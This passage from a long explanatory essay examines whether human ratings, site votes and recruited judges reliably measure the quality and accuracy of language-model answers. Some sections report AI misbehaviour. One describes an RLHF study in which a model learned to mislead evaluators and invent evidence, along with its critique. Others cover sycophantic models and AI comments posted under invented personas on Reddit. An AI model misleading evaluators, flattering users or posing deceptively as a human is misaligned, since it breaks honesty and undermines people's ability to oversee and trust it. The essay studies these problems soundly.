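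The coauthors' involvement probably doesn't explain the result, because *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the same pattern in a large sample of online participants. These participants also saw more empathy in a reply when they believed a physician had written it, whoever the real author was. If the judges in the original study had the same bias, recognizing ChatGPT's style despite the blinding would have lowered its score.

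The result of a comparison depends heavily on which human answers the model is compared with. Physicians on Reddit are volunteers, and many write only a line or two. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes a test in which assessors rated such replies alongside answers from two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nine of ten areas, at least 45% of the ratings for the physicians' replies were negative. A model can therefore be rated above these replies without being as good as a physician at work.

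*Human vs. artificial intelligence* has the opposite result. Physicians did better than ChatGPT in real counselling about drug treatment. Their replies were again much shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186, so longer replies aren't always judged better. The evaluators recognized nearly all of ChatGPT's replies, so their judgments were effectively not blind.

### Advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5

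*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares newer models' replies with top-voted Reddit advice, using 50 posts from a community for people who struggle with self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the top-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of votes, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 judges were teachers, coaches, therapists and human resources workers. The researchers call them experts but concede that they "may not technically be".

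The judges ranked both models clearly above the top-voted comment. The lead grew when they had to imagine the person following the advice for several months. They also rated every reply on six statements, including that it was clear and that it was likely to be effective. GPT-4o scored slightly above GPT-5 on all of them except the one about pleasing the reader over being objective.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks need not make a model a better adviser. Their evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Judges didn't find advice from GPT-5, the newer and generally stronger model, any better than GPT-4o's. They ranked the two models about level for overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o's lead in the long-term ranking was small enough to be due to chance.

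In these rankings, each reply's figure is its share of wins against the other three replies, not its preference rate against the top-voted comment alone. GPT-4o's figure includes its comparisons with GPT-5. Ranking four replies amounts to six pairwise choices, so the four figures always average 50%. Adding a terrible fifth reply would raise all four figures, though the replies would be no better.

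Length may again explain part of the result. In a follow-up with 25 of the posts, the researchers had a model edit the top-voted comments, which averaged 113 words, in two ways. The comments grew to an average of 317 words when the model found and fixed gaps by itself, but only to 120 when it followed suggestions from the first study's judges. New judges compared both sets with edited versions of GPT-4o's replies and ranked the long human comments best overall and the short ones worst. The content differed too, so this doesn't prove that the judges were rewarding length, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

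Contamination is less of a worry. The posts were old enough to have been in GPT-4o's training data, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on 20 posts from November 2025, and GPT-4o again beat the top-voted comment. This check is fairly weak because three of the researchers did the judging. The study didn't assess whether the advice was safe or whether it helped anyone who followed it.

### What preference rates are good evidence for

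As with ELQA, an answer key is no use here, because an ELI5 question has about 12 human answers on average and several may be good in different ways. The questions in these studies also come from people who wanted to know the answers, and they contain awkward details that invented questions often lack. The method is also cheap. Zellers and colleagues spent only about $400 per model while paying their workers at least $15 an hour.

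Preference rates are most convincing when used to rank systems that the same judges compared with the same reference. T5 beat Grover by 10 points in the autumn 2020 round of TuringAdvice and by 5 points in a February 2020 round. Both gaps were statistically significant.

The rates themselves were less steady, with T5 scoring 9.0% in February and 14.5% in the autumn. The difference could be chance, but the researchers had also loosened their screening of workers in between, and they suspected this had added random error. Random choices pull every rate towards 50%, so careless judges make a bad model look better. The conclusion that T5 gives better advice than Grover is therefore safer than any claim about how close T5 came to people.

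To support a claim about accuracy, a study has to ask judges about accuracy separately. Krishna and colleagues asked judges which answer was better and also which was more factually correct. Their system's answers won 14% of the time on the first question but only 2% on the second. The 2% figure comes from just 86 judgments. Most of the volunteers were computer scientists reading about history, politics and biology, and they said that experts would have been better judges of the facts.

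## What votes on answer sites measure

TuringAdvice and WebGPT used the top-voted Reddit answer as the human standard, and Behzad and colleagues guessed that site users would have rated many of GPT-3's answers highly. How much these comparisons and that guess show about accuracy depends on whether a high vote score is good evidence that an answer is right.

An answer's score is some evidence of its quality, mainly when two answers to the same question have very different scores. But the score also depends on how many people saw the answer, when they saw it and where it was on the page. Voters may upvote an answer because it sounds right or seems to work, without checking it.

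### What moves a score besides quality

A vote score is a total, so it grows with the audience. If 2% of readers upvote an answer, it gets 10 upvotes on a page with 500 readers and 1,000 on a page with 50,000. Comparing the scores of answers to different questions therefore shows almost nothing about which answer is better.

Answers to the same question don't always have the same readers. An answer posted within the hour collects votes from people who never see the one posted a week later. Votes also depend partly on luck: *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) cites a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Voters don't have to check an answer or finish reading it, and the same paper cites a finding that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on.

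A reply can also win votes by being entertaining. *Do LLMs Find Human Answers To Fact-Driven Questions Perplexing?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a New Yorker who asked whether anyone would like to talk about silverfish. One highly rated reply was "They are awful and it is alarming how fast they move." That suits a half-joking question, but it doesn't explain how to get rid of silverfish.

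Readers can see who wrote an answer, and well-known users get more votes. These users may write better answers, or voters may be impressed by their badges. To separate these explanations, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions a user had answered before. Someone who happens to answer a question that later becomes popular earns extra reputation, but shouldn't write better answers as a result.

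With this method, the estimated effect of gold badges on votes was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as in an ordinary regression. The method depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly. If users who pick popular questions are also better at writing answers people like, the estimate is too high.

### One artificial upvote

An answer that gets upvotes early may get more later because voters follow one another or because the answer is good. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor addressed this problem by assigning the first vote at random. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they needed a randomized experiment to separate the two explanations.

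The experiment ran for five months on a news site similar to Reddit and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers randomly assigned each comment to get one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or neither, so the comments in the three groups should have been equally good on average.

According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would upvote an ordinary comment, 66 would upvote one with the extra vote. Comments given the extra vote had final ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

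Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further downvotes, but other users responded by voting the comment up, and the two reactions cancelled out. If a fluent wrong answer pleases its first reader, that reader's upvote could have the same lasting effect as an artificial one.

The 25% effect may not carry over to a site like Stack Overflow. The experiment used comments on news stories, and such comments often aren't right or wrong. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, general news, "fun" or IT, the topic closest to programming questions. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference depends on how subjective a topic is, but the experiment couldn't settle this.

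### Position on the page

Sites that sort answers by score also give the early leader the best position. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of votes on Stack Exchange, reports that its analysis couldn't completely separate the effects of voters' shortcuts from those of answer quality. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, ran an experiment that could separate the two, using questions from English Language Learners, one of the two source sites for ELQA.

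Paid workers had to choose the most correct of two or eight posted answers. In one version of the test, each answer had a random score beside it, generated separately for each worker, and the highest score came first, as on the real site. The order had nothing to do with quality, but workers still chose an answer from the top half of the page 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight.

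The scores seem to have influenced workers' choices mainly by strengthening the effect of position. Among answers in the same position, workers weren't significantly more likely to choose one with a higher score. When scores were visible, workers also moved the mouse over answers lower down less often, which suggests they paid less attention to those answers.

A change to Stack Exchange's software made it possible to measure how the order of answers affects real votes. Until August 2009, the software listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it put them in random order. On Stack Overflow, the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get the next vote when it always came first than when the order was random.

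Burghardt and colleagues also compared their workers' choices with votes on non-technical Stack Exchange sites. With two answers on the page, the top one got almost the same share of the workers' choices as of the site votes. The top answer on a real site should usually be the better one, so it should have had a bigger lead there. They concluded that position probably matters more than quality on most pages.

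That conclusion may go too far. People who vote on a site chose to be there and may read more carefully than workers paid 50 cents for ten questions, so the two groups' shares could match for different reasons. When there were eight answers, real voters favored the top one more strongly than the workers did, so answer quality may still have influenced their votes.

### High scores for insecure code

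To find out whether votes follow correctness, researchers need to judge the answers independently of the votes. Chen, Fischer and colleagues did this for Stack Overflow answers about Java security in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019). They labeled the code with fixed rules. For example, code that accepts any security certificate counts as insecure.

| | Secure | Insecure |
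|---|---|---|
| Answers | 785 | 644 |
| Average vote score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Answers accepted by the asker | 297 | 239 |

Insecure answers had an average score nearly three times that of secure answers. But a test based on ranks, which a few extreme scores can't dominate, found no significant difference (p = 0.97), so a small number of very popular insecure answers probably account for the gap. Voters didn't consistently prefer insecure code, but readers couldn't use the score to avoid it either. Acceptance was no better a guide, since askers accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones.

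Insecure code can get upvotes because it fixes the problem the programmer sees. Suppose an app refuses to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate. An answer that turns off the check makes the error disappear, so the programmer upvotes it. An attacker can now impersonate the server, but nothing on the programmer's screen shows this. In the largest group of near-identical insecure answers, askers had accepted 13 of the 32 answers, and 25 of the 32 had no warning in the answer or the comments.

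Upvotes also continue to count after later findings show that an answer is wrong. For example, some insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 recommended methods that experts did not find to be broken until 2011 and 2012.

Answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points were insecure a little less often than answers overall (34% compared with 45%). An earlier study, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), found that insecure answers with a security warning scored higher than those without one. Voters may value the warning, or popular answers may attract more people who notice the problem.

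Security is hard for voters to judge because insecure code can still work. Chen and colleagues also sampled only code that appeared on the site more than once, so 45% isn't the error rate for Stack Overflow in general. Voters should be much better at spotting visible mistakes, such as "I can't access for Gmail".

### A scoring model trained only on upvotes

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) tested what a computer can learn about good answers from votes alone. They collected 905,000 Stack Exchange posts with several answers each and trained a small language model to give higher scores to the answers with more upvotes.

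The model scored pairs of answers that ChatGPT had written to the same question, one from relevant documents and the other from irrelevant ones. It gave the answer from relevant documents the higher score in only 30.9% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%. In a separate test on difficult research questions, it agreed with the majority of human judges about which of two machine-written answers was better only 38.3% of the time.

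If the votes had been pure noise, the model should have scored about 50%, so it must have learned a pattern associated with upvotes on human answers but with worse quality in these machine-written ones. Rosset and colleagues suspected that the style of the machine answers, noise in the votes and a lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange all contributed.

The next experiments support the last explanation. Adding answers to other questions as examples of bad answers raised the 30.9% to 52.8%, and also adding pairs of ChatGPT answers written with and without documents raised it to 82.3%. Stack Exchange users rarely get to vote on a polished answer built from the wrong sources, so a model can't learn from their votes to reject one. The result is therefore good evidence that votes on human answers can be a bad guide to machine answers, but not that voters like irrelevant answers.

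Seegmiller and colleagues measured how predictable 7,534 Reddit answers were to a language model and found that highly rated answers tended to be more predictable. GPT-3 builds its answers from likely tokens, so this is weak evidence that voters would have liked its answers. But the researchers didn't check whether the Reddit answers were correct, and TruthfulQA showed that a popular misconception can be very predictable.

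### What Reddit communities reward

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (September 2026) conducted a much larger study of Reddit, *The Wisdom of the Loudest*. They audited Reddit Answers, a feature that searches Reddit and writes an answer from users' comments, by submitting 10,000 questions from 20 communities where people seek advice or support. They also examined which kinds of writing earned higher scores than other comments in the same thread.

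Formal comments scored higher in votes, while comments that were positive in tone or about personal experience scored lower. Toxic and negative comments also scored higher, but both effects were very small. The audit measured style, not whether the advice was right, so it can't show whether formal comments deserved their votes.

A preference for formal writing wouldn't help every model. GPT-4o-mini's answers were more formal than the comments Reddit Answers quoted for the same questions, but GPT-5's were less formal.

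Reddit Answers also passes the effects of voting on to new readers. The median comment it used scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it left out. Only 0.53% of the comments it used scored zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. An early upvote can therefore help a comment get into a machine-written answer years later, and the reader of that answer may never look at the original discussion.

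### Machine answers that people voted on

Behzad and colleagues never posted GPT-3's answers, but in 2020 a GPT-3 bot called "thegentlemetre" spent more than a week replying to questions on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million members. Some of its posts, including one about homeless people living in elevator shafts, received hundreds of upvotes, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*.

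Readers noticed how quickly the bot replied before they noticed anything wrong with its answers. Gizmodo reported that long replies sometimes appeared within a minute of the question. One user asked how anybody could write so many long, deep posts so quickly, and the software engineer Philip Winston then traced the text to GPT-3.

The case shows that GPT-3 could win votes from people who thought it was human, but not how often. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that the bot posted once a minute. That would be about 10,000 posts in a week if it never stopped, so a few dozen highly upvoted posts would be a low success rate. AskReddit users also tend to ask for stories and opinions, such as what scares people more than dying, so upvotes there are weak evidence of how voters would treat a false explanation of English grammar.

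In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, users were flooding Stack Overflow with answers it had generated. The moderators temporarily banned these answers, which they said "have a high rate of being incorrect" (*AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow*, 2022).

The moderators banned ChatGPT's answers mainly because they usually looked good and took almost no effort to produce. Someone with relevant expertise had to read each one closely to find the mistake. Thousands arrived, many from people who couldn't or wouldn't check them, and the volunteers couldn't keep up. Voters deal with many of the wrong answers people post every day, but voting can only sort good answers from bad if enough qualified people read them.

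The ban was meant to be temporary but is still in force. The 29 July version of Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) is titled "Generative AI (e.g., ChatGPT) is banned". Users must write their own answers or properly cite other people's work. If the site finds that AI wrote an answer, it will probably delete the answer and take back any reputation earned from it.

In 2025, a third case showed that approval can reward persuasion. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there over several months, some from invented characters such as a trauma counselor. In their draft results, the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate. The moderators, who hadn't agreed to the experiment, made it public that April.

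Unlike an upvote, a delta explicitly rewards changing someone's mind. But a made-up personal history can be as persuasive as a true one, and the person awarding the delta had no way to check it. The high rate is evidence that the comments persuaded people, but it doesn't show whether their claims were accurate.

### When many voters do better than one judge

Votes would be excellent evidence of which answer is correct if many voters decided independently and each was more likely to be right than wrong. For example, if each voter has a 60% chance of picking the correct one of two answers, the majority among 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority among 101 about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out this effect for juries in the eighteenth century. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) lists sports betting and forecasts of company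 earnings among the areas where crowds have done well.

The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single voter when a mistake fools most people. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. Many voters would probably make the same mistake about insecure code that runs without errors, and adding more voters wouldn't help.

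Copied votes also add no information. If 100 people follow a first voter who is right 60% of the time, the crowd is right 60% of the time too. Real voters fall somewhere between complete independence and complete copying.

Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), in *GuessTheKarma*, tested how well Reddit scores match people's preferences. They showed people 400 pairs of images from the site, about 50 people per pair, and asked which image they preferred without first showing the scores. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, and in nearly 90% of pairs where one image was among the highest-scoring in its community and the other was in the bottom half.

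So a score of 40 against 35 means little, while 400 against 3 is fairly strong evidence of what people like. Pictures have no correct answer, so even the 90% figure measures taste. The evidence for explanations is weaker, but it also suggests that people tend to judge higher-scoring answers as better. ELQA raters gave top-rated answers higher marks for correctness than low-rated ones, and TuringAdvice judges preferred the second-highest-scoring advice to the highest only 41% of the time.

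Burghardt and colleagues found that people's choices were more informative once the effect of answer position was removed. When they averaged the choices over all the positions in which an answer had appeared, mostly the same answers were popular whether workers saw two answers or eight. They suggested that sites could initially hide scores and show each visitor the answers in a different order, then rank the answers by those votes.

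A score from reader votes could easily be better evidence than one careless judge's opinion, if most voters could recognize the mistake. Recruited judges miss errors too, and a study with two raters per question is unlikely to catch an error that both miss. Later readers of a question site can also correct mistakes. Chen and colleagues found a question about encrypting text where the asker accepted an insecure method in 2011, but commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013.

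## Whether human judges notice wrong answers

Researchers can tell recruited judges, but not voters, what to look for. But a judge can catch a false statement only if she already knows the truth, works it out or looks it up. The ELQA raters marked down GPT-3's explanation of "All that glitters is not gold", probably because any native speaker knows that "glitters" is a verb.

A judge who can't check an answer tends to go by how it is written. A fluent, detailed, well-organized and confident answer looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. Judging by style is reasonable with human writers, since people who know little about a topic often write short or hesitant answers. It is much less reliable with a language model, which has learned from its training text how experts write and can produce that style whether or not the content is true.

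### Programmers and ChatGPT's mistakes

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free, GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 517 Stack Overflow questions. The researchers checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52% of the answers. This took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer. The error rate was 45% for the most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed. ChatGPT was therefore less accurate on obscure topics, where a judge is also less likely to know the answer.

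Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, shown in the same format and without labels. They could search the web and run code, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time.

The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers well above ChatGPT's for correctness (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21). But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions incorrectly, so if the programmers had chosen without regard to correctness, about 62% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the difference between 62% and 77% could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that errors made an answer more appealing.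 It does suggest that when a programmer liked ChatGPT's answer, an error did little to change their preference.

Seven of the 12 programmers said that clear, thorough explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors, but a study this small could easily miss one. The programmers had the most trouble when they had to run code or read long documentation to check an answer. Stack Overflow's moderators had given a similar reason for banning ChatGPT's answers.

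### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of texts to separate it from content. They told several language models to write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

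| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts and the most in the cautious texts, which is the reverse of the true order. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers had designed the experiment, so they weren't neutral judges, and they checked only 300 examples for each type of error, but neither problem can explain a gap as large as that between 2.2% and 24.6%.

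The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes assessing two texts for seven kinds of error. Few people could check the facts properly in that time.

Other crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because better texts sounded more assertive.

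Judges also had trouble rating each quality separately. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a text written for a different request, the judges correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, though its facts hadn't changed. A bad overall impression evidently affected how they judged the facts. A good impression could do the same, which is a concern for any study where one judge rates both style and correctness, as in ELQA.

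### Useful-looking answers with poor citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four chatbots that searched the web and cited sources in their answers. For each of 1,450 queries, a judge first rated how helpful and informative the answer seemed, then opened the cited pages and checked whether they supported each sentence.

| | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Sentences fully supported by citations | Citations that support their sentence |
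|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

The judges gave the four chatbots an average usefulness rating of 4.50 out of 5, while citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences. They rated YouChat the most useful, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine.

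The correlation between usefulness and the accuracy of the citations was −0.96, but it was calculated from the averages of only four chatbots, so one unusual chatbot could account for most of it. Part of the correlation can also be explained without assuming that the judges missed errors. Bing Chat often copied sentences from the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate, but the sentences didn't always answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which the judges were right to find less useful.

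In the study, a high usefulness rating didn't guarantee that an answer's sources supported it. Unsupported sentences can still be true, so the study doesn't show that half of what the chatbots wrote was false.

### What experts look for

The WebGPT paper raised the concern that its judges couldn't easily check technical claims. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts with degrees and work experience in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from text-davinci-002, an earlier GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, which was given no examples in its prompt. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice.

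The experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time, averaged over the seven fields. The rate was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were the longest and most complex. The figure for law comes from one expert and ten questions, so the rates for single fields are rough. In a separate comparison of two human answers, the experts chose the one with more upvotes 62.4% of the time.

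Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from WebGPT's judges. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs, and WebGPT's judges in 20. One expert, for instance, rejected an answer because it implied that blood thinners break up clots, which they don't. A reader without medical knowledge would have had no particular reason to look that up. Both groups most often decided by how easy the answer was to understand. Completeness decided the choice more often for the experts (12 times against 6), while WebGPT's judges relied more on conciseness and specific detail.

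The two groups saw different questions, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Nobody checked the experts' choices against an answer key, so the study doesn't show how many errors they caught, though it is good evidence of what experts pay attention to.

Two experts who compared the same answers chose the same one about 80% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a stricter measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues didn't regard the disagreements as mistakes, because experts can reasonably differ over whether a complete answer is better than a clear one, so they advise against asking judges for a single overall verdict.

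The study also tested whether automatic scores could predict the experts' choices. ROUGE agreed with the expert 58% of the time and BERTScore 57%, when guessing would get 50%. Both compare an answer with a reference answer, which is a poor way to judge an explanation. Most of the other scores measure only the answer's wording or its relevance to the question, so they can't detect a well-written falsehood. The most accurate score came from a small GPT-3 model trained on the preferences of WebGPT's judges, and it agreed with the expert 69% of the time.

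Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices 68% of the time. Longer answers are often more complete, which the experts said they valued, but they may also have favored length itself. The data can't separate these explanations.

### Why sounding human is a different test

GPT-3 became famous partly because people couldn't tell its writing from a person's. Brown and colleagues gave it three news articles as examples, along with the title and subtitle of a new one, and had it write an article of about 200 words. They then asked people whether a person or a model had written it. *ArguGPT* (2023) reports 80 participants. The participants were right 76% of the time about articles from the smallest version of GPT-3 but, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), only 52% of the time about those from the full model.

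GPT-3 had only a headline to work from and no access to the facts behind it, so it had to make up the details. An article could therefore pass as a reporter's work even if almost nothing in it was true. The 52% figure is evidence that GPT-3 could write like a journalist, but not that its articles were accurate. Brown and colleagues noted that factual mistakes could reveal that an article was machine-written, but a reader has to know the facts to notice them.

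In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with stories, local news and recipes. The 390 people who saw GPT-3's texts mixed with human ones identified the source correctly 49.9% of the time. In a sample of their explanations, remarks about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as remarks about content. People also disagreed about whether spelling mistakes suggested a human or a machine.

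People who recognize a model's writing can still miss its errors. In Kabir and colleagues' study, programmers correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, mostly from its style and length, but still missed many of its wrong answers.

### Training a model on what judges approve

If judges miss errors, their ratings also become worse training data. When people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score confident wrong answers higher, and training a language model on those scores makes such answers more common.

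Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. They trained a small model, Llama 2, to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, although the model had become no better at the task. It had learned to argue more consistently and to make up more convincing evidence. For programming problems, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

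Even before the training, the evaluators made the wrong decision 42.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens and took around 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes the evaluators could only search for relevant passages.

The training had a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could earn a higher reward only by making its answers seem correct.

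One of the experiments was repeated with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. The tests with human evaluators and the other experiments were not repeated.

The original human results still show that a model can become much more convincing without becoming more accurate, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when the model can learn the right answers. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation, so the disagreement is partly about how often real judges cannot check what they approve. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly exaggerates the effect.

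### Flattery

A judge may also reward an answer for agreeing with her. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to agree with users at the expense of the truth. GPT-3 did something like this when it told the learner that "glitters" is "indeed plural", as he already believed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

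*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes mathematically when training makes a model agree with users more. This happens when answers that agree with the user are more common among the model's highest-reward answers than among all the answers it could give before training. The reward model doesn't have to favor agreement in every case.

People seem to like flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-flattering model's. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say the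 model they chose gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. In one test, a user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question. The model finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree. All versions scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary knowledge questions, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in to pressure without changing its underlying knowledge.

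Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to prioritize accuracy and 4.41 for the one without special instructions. Trust was also lower for the version told to prioritize accuracy, at 3.73 against 4.26.

Policy questions like these have no answer key, so the study doesn't show that people prefer false answers. People may have disliked the more accurate version's tone, which the researchers didn't control for. The versions told to flatter also scored no higher than the ordinary model, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users so often.

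### What helps judges catch errors

Judges need enough time to check an answer and something to check it against. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to look things up but probably didn't have time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the source but too little time to read it, and a bonus for correct decisions didn't make up for that.

Dividing the answer into claims also helps. Liu, Zhang and Liang's judges had the cited page for each sentence and only had to decide whether it supported that sentence. When three judges checked the same answers, any two agreed at least 82% of the time, and checking took about four minutes per answer. This is a quick way to detect unsupported statements, but it can't detect a false statement that also appears on the cited page.

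Checking whether claims are true takes longer. Kabir and colleagues spent 25 minutes per answer labeling errors sentence by sentence, while the programmers in their test spent about four minutes on each question's two answers. The labelers also had the accepted human answer to compare with, so time alone may not explain why they found more errors than the programmers did. At first, the labelers' agreement was only 0.45 on the kappa scale. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and clarified the definitions.

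An easier change is to ask judges about errors before asking for an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that when judges first went through a list of possible errors, their scores were more closely related to the errors they had marked. This makes judges give more weight to the mistakes they notice, but it doesn't help with the ones they miss. A short training session may not help much either. The best one Clark and colleagues tried, three practice texts with explanations, raised people's accuracy at recognizing GPT-3's writing to only 55%. They didn't test whether it helped people find factual errors.

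Models can do some of the checking. Xu and colleagues tested QAFactEval, a program that uses language models to compare an answer with source documents. In 149 comparisons between WebGPT's answers and human ones, it gave the higher score to the answer that people had judged more factual 69% of the time, better than any other automatic score. It did no better than chance at predicting which answer people preferred overall, a further sign that preference and accuracy are different.

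A method that catches one kind of error can miss another. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on the misleading answers from Wen and colleagues' own model. They also noted that most research on having models criticize answers, write test cases or debate each other hadn't tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

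Naveed and Fain relied on model judges for much of their 2026 study. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses twice, in both orders, because a model judge may favor whichever comes first. GPT-5.6 Sol graded people's emails without being told which version of the assistant had helped each person. Naveed and Fain recommend checking such grades against human ones but hadn't yet done so. Agreement with human grades would be more reassuring about the quality of an email, which any careful reader can assess, than about facts, because a model and a person can both mark the same false answer as correct.

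## From an average score to reliability

Even if every rating were exactly right, a learner couldn't tell from the average whether she could rely on the next answer, because very different sets of answers can have the same average.

### Two answerers with the same average

One answerer gets a rating of 4 out of 5 for every answer. Another gets 5 for three-quarters of its answers and 1 for the rest, so its average is also 4 (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1). The two would look equal in a study that reported only averages, though judges would prefer the second one's answer 75% of the time.

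A learner who asks the second answerer ten questions has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of getting at least one answer rated 1. Whether that matters depends on how she uses the answers. If she wants ideas for an essay title, she can throw out the bad ones, so the second answerer is probably the better choice. If she copies grammar explanations into her notes, she should use the first.

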